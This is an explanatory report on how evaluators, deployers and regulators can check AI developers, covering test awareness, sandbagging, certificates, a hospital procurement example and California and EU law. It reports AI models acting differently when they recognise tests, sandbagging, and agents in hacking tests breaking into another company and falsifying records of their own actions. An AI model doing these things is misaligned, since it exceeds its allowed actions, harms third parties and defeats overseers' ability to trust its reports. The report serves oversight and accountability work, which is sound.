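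A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. That makes some sense, since a model that takes a warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample, but their results are a good reason not to assume that recognising a test always makes a model look better.

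OpenAI is trying to make its tests more realistic, but it says that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, even if the evaluator built it from real conversations. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors have to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt objected that sampling real interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate problems.

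Records of real use are the best evidence of how a model treats its users, but by the time they exist, any harm has already happened. An evaluator judging whether a model should be released has to use tests, and can check afterwards whether the tests predicted what the model did, as Hsu and Arnesen tried to do.

As an easier step, Li and colleagues suggest publishing a measure of how recognisable a test is alongside its results. A reader could then give less weight to a perfect score on a test that every model recognises. Evaluators with white-box access can go further by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which this changed how the model behaved on safety questions. If a model behaves just as well after such a change, its clean result is more convincing.

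### Looking in the wrong place

Even a perfect test can find faults only in the models it is run on. Suppose a developer has 40 internal checkpoints, of which two have a fault, and a reviewer examines five at random. Assume, generously, that she always spots the fault if it is there. The chance that both faulty checkpoints are among the 35 she doesn't examine is (35/40) × (34/39), or about 76 per cent. She would have to examine 12 checkpoints to have a slightly better than even chance of finding a fault, and 31 to be 95 per cent sure.

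The evaluator can improve her odds by choosing well, for instance by picking checkpoints from around the time the training logs show a sudden change in behaviour. If the developer chooses the five checkpoints, nobody can calculate the odds, because they depend on how it chose. Under the terms of its work at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research will get "selected" unreleased models and training checkpoints. Transluce will get a handful of models. OpenAI may have chosen them sensibly, but a reader can't treat them as a random sample.

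The contracts help somewhat with this. Apollo Research's reports will list questions it couldn't assess. Transluce will see many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and these might help it decide which other models to ask for, although OpenAI can refuse those requests.

Choosing the wrong target can also lead to the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues describe, in which a reviewer judges one system correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the company. Each of these four problems has a partial remedy.

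**Examining the best-behaved system.** A company's best-known chatbot is often the product its staff and the public watch most closely, so it may well be the safest thing the company makes. The company may also have preview versions for business partners, models adapted for a single customer, and copies of its weights in a data centre the customer controls. A good report on the chatbot misleads readers who take it as a report on the company, even if everything in it is true. The auditor should ask for a list of every model and system in use, choose from it herself, and consider what the company may have left off.

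**Later changes of configuration.** Suppose an auditor approves the system behind a hospital's appointment assistant. The following month, the developer connects it to web search and sends some requests to a different model at busy times. The assistant is now different from the one the auditor approved, even though the weights the auditor tested haven't changed. Brundage and colleagues want a report to lapse automatically when a material change breaks one of the assumptions it lists. They would review slow-moving things such as governance once or twice a year, review again after releases and incidents, and have software monitor settings that change daily. In aviation, an organisation must similarly apply to amend its approval when it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI developers update their systems far more often, so an approval might not last a week if every small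 change counted, and nobody has agreed how big a change should count.

Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. If one component of an assistant can read patients' records and another can send email, each could pass its own test, but together they could send a patient's records to a stranger. Testing components separately can also overstate risk, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. Testing the assembled system in realistic conditions addresses both problems, but components can be combined in more ways than anyone can test, so the auditor has to guess which combinations matter.

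A company can protect its product well and its internal systems poorly. A thief who takes the weights from a poorly guarded server can run the model without any of the public service's filters, so the auditor's approval of those filters no longer matters. Security testers already know how to look for such weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the testers' findings, even if the company hired the testers separately, so that there is no gap between the two jobs.

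Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should audit the whole company, and warn that they can easily end up auditing what is easiest to inspect instead of what is riskiest. But an auditor with a fixed budget who covers everything will cover most of it thinly. A deep review of one training run may be more useful than a quick review of the whole company, provided that readers don't mistake it for a review of the whole company.

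The wording of the conclusion therefore matters. Brundage and colleagues give an example from the lowest of their assurance levels, in which an auditor who had three weeks and access only to the model's inputs and outputs reports that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This finding covers only one system. It leaves open whether that system can help unreliably or with well-known attacks, and whether another of the company's systems could help more.

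### Abilities that a test can't reach

When evaluators test a model for a dangerous ability, a clean result means the model failed the test. It may have failed only because the evaluators didn't draw the ability out, a problem specialists call weak elicitation. OpenAI gives an example from its own simulated cyberattacks. GPT-5.5 did better when the software around it condensed earlier work, so that the model retained important details during a long task. An evaluator who left that feature out would have reported that the model was less capable.

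Small numbers of attempts make this worse. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a simulated attack, its true success rate could still be almost 14 per cent by the formula above. At $50 per attempt, an attacker could then expect to spend about $360 per success. (These numbers are illustrative too.) OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate, because a model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. An evaluator who has seen no successes can report the lowest plausible expected cost given the results.

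Evaluators can also make their tests more demanding. OpenAI asks outside testers to run its models at least once through Codex, as ordinary users might, and not only through a direct connection to the model. For tests of safeguards, it recommends the strongest credible attack that a particular kind of adversary could mount with its resources, and warns that giving testers too large a budget can exaggerate the danger. The evaluator still has to decide what resources a real attacker would have. Attackers may also have better tools next year, so an unchanged model could do more than it did in the test.

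A model may also do worse on a test than it can, which specialists call sandbagging. This would make a dangerous ability look absent. Apollo Research was checking for it when it gave GPT-5.5 reasons to score badly. To learn whether evaluators would notice sandbagging, researchers have to set up cases where somebody knows which models are doing it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some to underperform on tests under certain conditions and others as decoys, and a second team tried to tell them apart. An exercise like this can show how often a detection method misses sandbagging, which an audit of a real model can't. But a model deliberately trained to underperform may be easier or harder to catch than one that learned to do so by itself.

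A model may score poorly because some of the tasks are broken. OpenAI says broken problems are common enough for evaluators to treat them as a standard risk. A task may lack a file the model needs, or the scoring may demand a detail the instructions never mentioned. If every ExploitGym task that OpenAI's models had never solved were impossible, a model that solved all the others would score only 78 per cent, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it lacked about a fifth of the skill being tested.

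Tasks that leak into training data have the opposite effect, because they raise scores. This makes a test for dangerous abilities more cautious, but it can make a test of good behaviour too lenient, since a model may have learned the right answers to those questions and nothing more general. Evaluators can check whether a model can already give a task's details before the test starts, and read a sample of the successes and failures. Keeping tasks private, as SecureBio does, also helps, but outsiders then can't inspect them for mistakes.

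The last limit is the length of the tasks in the evaluation. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it expects the model to complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It compares models using the same tasks and scoring and a small set of harnesses, so that differences in results are more likely to reflect differences between the models. But if a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR can't tell how far beyond them its horizon extends. In May 2026, METR said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours".

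METR can add longer tasks, and it has expanded its set before and retested models on the new one. But long tasks are expensive to make, because someone generally has to complete each one to find out how long it takes. In the meantime, readers can do no better than treat the estimate as a minimum. The danger is that a company sets a threshold beyond what the tests can measure, such as a model that can carry out month-long research projects by itself. An evaluator whose longest task takes two days could then truthfully report that no test had shown a model crossing the threshold, however capable the model was.

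## How a deployer can check a developer

An organisation that buys access to a model has to choose a supplier whose training logs and internal emails it can't see.

Some of a deployer's questions concern the developer's conduct, such as whether staff ran the safety tests that the system card describes, whether they keep customers' documents out of the training data, and whether they would disclose a security breach. Other questions concern whether the model suits a particular use. For example, a property company may want to know whether the model can find the break clause in a Polish lease, and how often it invents one.

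The deployer can settle only the fitness questions by testing the model itself. It is often better placed to do this than the developer or an auditor, because it has the leases and the people who know what is in them. But even testing the model on 10,000 leases would not show who approved the release. At most, a test might expose a false claim about the product, such as that the model always cites the right page.

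Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that nobody can independently distinguish a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. For example, a customer choosing a supplier in June could not have known about the break-ins that Anthropic later found in its old records.

### What a certificate certifies

A deployer can start with the system card. It should check that the card covers the version on sale and look for weaknesses that matter to its own work. System cards usually contain more about risks such as bioweapons than about everyday work such as handling leases. The deployer should also read the usage policy, which sets out the developer's requirements for customers, before testing anything. The policy may forbid the intended use, or allow it only if a qualified person reviews the output.

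Suppliers also offer certificates, which are easy to misread. SOC 2 is technically a report rather than a certificate. In it, an accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as availability and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months. A Type 2 report might show whether the company promptly cut off former employees' access to customer data, but not whether the model is accurate. Customers can usually read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, and it is worth reading because it lists the exceptions the auditor found and the precautions customers have to take themselves.

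Even a clean SOC 2 report depends on an honest audit. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recounts how a whistleblower in 2026 accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies through the SOC 2 process, of fabricating evidence for hundreds of customers. Delve denied issuing fake reports and said that independent licensed auditors write the final ones, according to TechInformed. During the dispute, malware hit LiteLLM, whose software connects companies' applications to AI models. LiteLLM's website advertised both a SOC 2 report and a certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard. Its chief executive, Dholakia, later announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would redo both and look for independent auditors. Proper audits might not have stopped the malware, but customers who had relied on the report and certificate had to start their checks again.

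To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, a certification body audits its management system in two stages and then returns periodically, as DQS's *ISO 42001 Explained* describes. The company defines the scope, which can be a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. A developer could therefore certify the team that sells to businesses and leave out the team that trains the models. The scope appears on the certificate, so a buyer can quickly check which teams it covers.

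AIUC-1 comes closest of the three to testing a product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents. Its more than 50 controls cover problems such as unauthorised actions and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack the agent. AIUC runs test attacks on the agent every quarter, and an outside auditor reviews the supplier's evidence once a year. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first authorised auditor, explains that the certificate covers a specific deployment, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation.

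Zeltser is more wary in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the supplier decides which product to certify and which tools and data to include. The supplier also chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certified suppliers can buy. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps suppliers fix their gaps before it tests them. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if it certified a dangerous agent, because it would have to pay the claims. This gives AIUC an incentive to be strict, but only for agents it insures and harms its policies cover.

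Zeltser recommends that buyers ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and request the latest quarterly results. A deployer could not learn from any of these certificates whether a frontier developer followed its own safety framework. It would need a compliance review or a report from an embedded evaluator, if one exists.

### Questions and contract terms

Large buyers send suppliers questionnaires. One of the most detailed accompanies the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 control objectives in 18 areas. Braidwood, whose company GLACIS works in this market, calls the questionnaire the de facto baseline for vetting AI suppliers. Suppliers assess themselves at level 1 of the Alliance's scheme, while level 2 involves an audit. When a supplier cites the scheme, the buyer should ask which level it has reached, because a level 1 answer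 may have had no outside check.

The wording of the questions matters more than their number. Almost any developer can truthfully answer yes to "Do you test your models for safety?" It is harder to answer vaguely when the deployer asks which version the outside testers examined, when they finished, and whether staff were already using the model by then. A refusal to answer is also informative. Written answers are useful even if the deployer can't check them, because a supplier that gives a false answer to win a contract may be liable for it.

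The contract can then turn some answers into obligations. Four terms matter most:

- **Audit rights.** A single customer rarely has the staff or the bargaining power to inspect a frontier developer. Several customers can share the cost of one inspection, an arrangement known as a pooled audit. A proposal from the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, discusses this option for banks.
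- **Notice of incidents.** Many clauses of this kind cover only breaches of the customer's own data. A deployer with such a clause would have had no right to hear that its supplier's models had broken into other companies during tests. A wider clause would include serious misconduct by the model that the customer uses, wherever it happened, and set a deadline.
- **Fixed versions and notice of changes.** Developers often let customers choose a dated version of a model and announce when they will withdraw it. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice. The customer should ask whether the promise also covers the filters and other software around the model.
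- **Indemnity.** This is a promise to cover the customer's losses from certain claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered business customers indemnity against copyright claims, but that wouldn't help a deployer whose client sued over an invented lease clause.

In *Response to Consultation*, its comments on the Board's proposal, AIUC counts audit rights and notice of changes among the evidence a bank should hold before it approves a risky use of AI. AIUC also wants banks to classify incidents in a common way and to include near misses. Most small buyers will have to accept the developer's standard terms, but they can still decide not to use the model for anything that would need better terms.

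### Insurers and public buyers

Insurers can require evidence that a deployer couldn't get. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, has insurance for what its voice agents do. According to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*, it qualified through AIUC-1 certification, which involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks. The insurer's money is at stake, so its willingness to cover an agent is some evidence that the agent is safe. Coverage is weaker evidence if the policy has a low limit or excludes the harm the deployer is worried about.

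Deployers should also read their own insurance policies. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments to decide whether policies may exclude AI risks. The researchers want governments to decide quickly, and to require explicit cover for AI risks from the frontier developers they buy from.

Unlike most customers, governments can write their demands into procurement rules. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies that buy large language models to obtain the acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for them to report problems. A hospital can already get most of this from the developer's website. Brundage and colleagues would go much further and make outside audits a condition of public contracts, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A health ministry that buys for 200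 hospitals could insist on an audit that none of them could get alone.

### How buyers check in practice

Few buyers seem to use these instruments fully. Ncontracts, which sells software for managing suppliers, surveyed 173 people in financial services between November 2025 and January 2026. MBA Newslink's *Ncontracts* reports that 72 per cent were only partly aware of which suppliers used AI, and no organisation felt extremely confident about managing the risk. A September 2025 survey of 136 organisations, summarised in stateofai.pages.dev's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, found that 15 per cent had AI clauses in their codes of conduct for suppliers, and 14 per cent had audited at least half of their suppliers. Mitratech's *Third‑Party AI* reports that few organisations had ever dropped a supplier over AI. Companies that sell supplier management tools have an interest in reporting that buyers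 manage suppliers badly, but the three results are at least consistent.

ASTP, the US health department's technology office, found that 71 per cent of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, for example to identify patients likely to be readmitted. Of these hospitals, 82 per cent reported evaluating their tools for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias, and 79 per cent reported evaluating them after introduction, according to Healthcare Dive. An analysis of 2,425 hospitals in 2023, described by the University of Minnesota, gave lower figures of 61 per cent for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. The two studies may have counted differently, so hospitals have not necessarily improved that much in a year.

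The Minnesota researchers also found that hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to evaluate their models than poorer hospitals or those that relied on outside developers. So the hospitals that most need to check their supplier are among the least likely to do it. These figures don't cover tools that write text. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), based on a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders, reports significant gaps in how their organisations validate AI and in their environments for testing it.

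### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act gives some downstream firms a right to information, depending on their role. A company is a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or uses it under its own name. A hospital that builds a tool on a paid model is both a provider and a deployer, while one that buys the finished tool is only a deployer.

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that build systems on it. The documentation must help them understand what the model can and can't do, and it must cover the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, technical requirements and some information about the training data. It doesn't have to include the results of safety tests, which developers of the most capable models must document for the AI Office. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice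 also promise to answer these companies' reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days. According to CMS, a law firm, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. The provider of such a system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from CERRE, a research centre in Brussels, explains that this requirement extends to suppliers of models. It also notes that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles the Act defines.

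Responsibility can also pass to the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then has to help the new one meet its duties. But according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, that obligation does not apply if the original provider expressly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A deployer that ignores such a restriction could therefore take on the original provider's duties and lose its right to that provider's help.

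Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they suspect that it poses a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also make sure that any input data they control is relevant.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment and credit checks. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. Until then a deployer has to get similar protection through its contract. Under the EU's older data protection law, an organisation that hands personal data to a supplier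 for processing must be able to audit how the supplier handles it. That right doesn't cover how the supplier trains or tests its models.

### A hospital chooses a model

Suppose an EU hospital wants a model to summarise patients' records, so that a doctor can read one page before an appointment instead of 80. The hospital's main worry is that a summary will leave out an allergy or include another patient's diagnosis. It also wants to know what happens to the records, and whether the developer would tell it about a serious fault in the model.

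A deployer can test a model's accuracy itself. A hospital, for example, might have the model summarise 200 old patient records and ask two doctors to compare each summary with the record. At 20 minutes per record, this would take each doctor about 67 hours. The doctors should also grade summaries that colleagues wrote, without knowing which are which, so that the hospital can compare the model's summaries fairly with the ones patients get now.

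A random sample won't contain many of the rare cases that could kill a patient. The hospital can therefore build 50 records with known traps, such as a penicillin allergy mentioned once in a nine-year-old letter, two contradictory lists of medicines, or a blood test that belongs to someone else. It should run these again whenever the developer announces a change, and once a month in case the developer makes an unannounced one.

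The hospital also has to test its doctors. If they stop opening the full record because the summaries are usually good, a rare omission becomes more dangerous than it was in the test of the summaries. The hospital could run a trial that puts deliberate mistakes in some summaries and measures how often doctors notice them, with a colleague stepping in before any mistake reaches a patient.

Once the tool is in use, the hospital should keep the record as the model received it, the model's version, the summary, and any corrections the doctor made. AIUC gives banks similar advice and warns them not to rely on the model's displayed reasoning in place of these records.

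| Claim | Evidence the hospital can get | Who could verify the rest | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries are accurate and complete | Its own tests and doctors' corrections | Another hospital that repeats the test | Rare omissions, and results for kinds of patient missing from the sample |
| The developer won't change the model without notice | A contract term; monthly reruns of the 50 difficult records | An auditor with the developer's release logs | Changes too subtle for 50 records to reveal |
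| The developer doesn't train on patients' records | A contract term; a SOC 2 report that covers privacy | An auditor who can search the training data; a data protection authority | Copies outside the systems that the auditor searched |
| The developer follows its safety framework | The framework, the system card and any published reviews | A compliance reviewer with internal records | Decisions that left no record |
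| The developer will disclose serious incidents | A contract term; its past disclosures | An embedded evaluator with access to incident records | Incidents that nobody noticed |

The hospital can rely less on claims it can't verify. It can remove names and addresses before sending a record. It can also prevent the tool from sending messages or editing the record, so a misbehaving model can do little more than write a bad summary. If it keeps its test records and instructions in a form that works with other models, it can change supplier after an incident.

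Many hospitals will buy the tool from their records software supplier and have no contract with the developer. They can ask the supplier what it checked about the developer. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, AIUC-1 requires certified suppliers to have a process for vetting the companies whose models they use. If a supplier can't produce the results of its vetting, its assurances about the developer probably aren't reliable.

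### Whether relying on an audit is reasonable care

Suppose the tool omits an allergy, a patient is harmed, and the hospital defends itself by citing an independent auditor's favourable report on the developer. The law varies between countries, but courts generally ask what a reasonable organisation would have done in the same position.

The hospital has a good argument, because the auditor had access to the developer's systems and the hospital did not. Hospitals don't test the steel in their lifts and aren't expected to. If relying on an audit never counted in a deployer's favour, deployers would have less reason to ask for audits and developers would have less reason to commission them.

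The auditor probably did not examine the deployer's own system. AIUC points out that an assessment of the underlying model can't establish whether an organisation has proper controls over a system built on it. AIUC has a commercial interest in this view because it sells assessments of such systems, but it is right. No audit of the developer would cover the hospital's instructions to the model, the quality of its scanned letters or the time its doctors have to read. A legal memo for company boards, reposted by American Legal Blogger, warns that businesses are accountable for the output of AI tools they buy and that the usual checks on suppliers are not enough. Mondaq reports a similar view of SOC 2, that organisations which relied on a flawed report may be liable themselves.

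The hospital can therefore reasonably rely on an audit for questions about the developer's conduct, provided that it has read the report, checked the report's scope, date and assurance level, and knows of nothing that contradicts the findings. If records had leaked from the developer's servers, an audit that covered those servers would be a good defence. In the allergy case, the audit would be almost irrelevant, and the hospital would have to show that it had tested the summaries and given its doctors a realistic chance to catch a mistake.

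The hospital is harder to judge if the auditor examined an earlier version of the model. Say the audit was in March and the developer moved its customers to a new version in June. The auditor's findings about security and decision-making may still hold, but its findings about the model's behaviour may not. If the developer gave notice, the hospital should have rerun its own tests and asked the auditor or the developer which findings still applied. AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment over a complete one where the organisation can show which parts the change did not affect. A hospital that made these checks could reasonably use the new version while it waited for the next audit.

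If the developer gave no notice of the change, much of the blame shifts to it, especially if the contract required notice. A hospital that never asked for notice has a weaker excuse, since everybody in the field knows that models change. The hospital could also stay on the March version, but it might then miss fixes for faults found since.

The defence is weakest if the hospital has retrained the model, for example on 5,000 summaries that its own doctors wrote, because the auditor never saw the resulting model. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that further training could weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests even when the training data was harmless. Retraining might improve the summaries but worsen some other behaviour, and only the hospital would have a reason to check. It should run the same tests on the original and the retrained model, including tests of behaviour it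 did not intend to change, and ask the developer whether its filters still apply.

EU law would probably not treat the hospital as the developer of a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that status applies only to companies that use more than about a third of the original training's computing power, which is far more than any hospital would use. But if the summariser counts as a high-risk medical device and the retraining as a substantial modification, the hospital would become the summariser's provider once the rules apply in August 2028. It would then have to demonstrate the system's safety itself, and an audit of the original model would be only a small part of the evidence.

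## What the law lets regulators demand

A developer can refuse to answer a customer's questions about its conduct, and the customer's only remedy may be to buy from somebody else. Regulators have begun to gain the legal right to demand answers. Depending on the law, they can require developers to publish documents, report incidents, undergo independent audits or open their models to inspection. Developers write the published documents themselves, but officials who inspect a model can look for things the developer left out or never noticed.

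### Duties to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the leading example of a duty to publish. It came into force on 1 January 2026. *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

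California law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased weights, and the risks of models it uses internally. The developer sets its own thresholds, but it must follow its framework and can face a penalty if it doesn't. A compliance review of a large developer is therefore partly a check on whether it obeyed the law.

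The developer can still rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. This rule would not have prevented Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. The law may also encourage vagueness, because a court could more easily find that a company broke a promise to finish a named test before every release than a promise to do "appropriate" testing.

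Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system card can serve as one. In the report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It could meet the last requirement by stating that no outside evaluators did. It may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

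SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition does not cover a medical summary that omits a patient's allergy, however seriously the patient is harmed.

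SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeats a claim that nobody in the company has checked may be acting in good faith, but a court could still find the statement unreasonable.

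The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than two hours, so the publicity of a lawsuit may worry it more than the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act relies less on publication. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but they prepare detailed technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities.

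### Duties to report incidents

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents.

The definition of a critical incident is strict. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

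It is unclear whether this definition would have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, which leaves only the deception clause. OpenAI might have had to report the incident under that clause, because some agents had falsified records of their own actions and ExploitGym was a test of hacking rather than deception. But a lawyer could have argued that the falsifications did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The Assembly analysis shows that amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that in September 2026 Newsom asked experts to consider widening the definition to include loss-of-control incidents such as the break-in.

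Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines according to the harm. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a cybersecurity breach.

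These deadlines might have made little difference in that case, because OpenAI disclosed its part the day after discovering it. A report on the warning signs its staff had seen in late May would have been far more useful, but California's law would not have covered those signs. Regulators will learn of such signs only if the law requires developers to report near misses and developers train staff to recognise them.

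Customers will learn little from California's incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report borderline cases, but it also means the hospital in the earlier example would still need a contract term requiring its supplier to tell it about incidents.

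California's regulators also receive some evidence about models that never reach the public. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Officials do not receive the assessment itself, so they depend on the developer to include any worrying findings in the summary.

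Employees can fill some of these gaps. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, and report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter.

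These whistleblower protections do not cover disclosures to outside evaluators. An OpenAI engineer who told the attorney general that her team had switched off a monitor might be protected, but one who told only METR would need protection from another law. Someone whose job doesn't involve managing these risks would also have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations Newsom released in November would extend the protections to contractors and former employees, but the article does not mention covering disclosures to evaluators.

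### Mandatory independent audits

Illinois has gone further than California or New York by requiring independent audits every year, starting in 2028, under SB 315. California's SB 53 once included an audit requirement, but legislators removed it before they passed the bill.

California has since concentrated on deciding who may call themselves an auditor. SB 813, enacted in September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to do so, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Each designated organisation must report to the agency and the legislature every year. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. An earlier version also included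 minimum standards for audits that other state laws require, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025).

Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Newsom's order of 18 September speeds up preparations for independent oversight. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027. California could therefore have licensed inspectors before it decides which companies must admit them.

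An early version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. It would have made certification valuable, but it would have put injured people at a disadvantage in court because of an approval from a body whose customers were the developers.

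The order also asked whether California should require large developers to have verification organisations on site. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the emergency office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report's main proposals include requiring large developers to accept independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

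The report therefore recommends mandatory, continuing outside assessment. But neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters' account mentions a duty to house evaluators inside the company, as Anthropic does voluntarily with METR. This omission may matter less if the evaluators' access is good enough. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the outside organisations would have sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators unredacted findings. OpenAI's contracts, by contrast, let the company remove evidence before outsiders see it.

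The state would also license auditors, and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. According to CalMatters, the report asks California to consider assigning auditors itself, so that developers no longer pick them. It would also cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

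None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Public opinion probably won't be the obstacle. Jefferson Public Radio reported that in a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models.

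### Powers to inspect

The European Commission has broader powers over AI developers than any American regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

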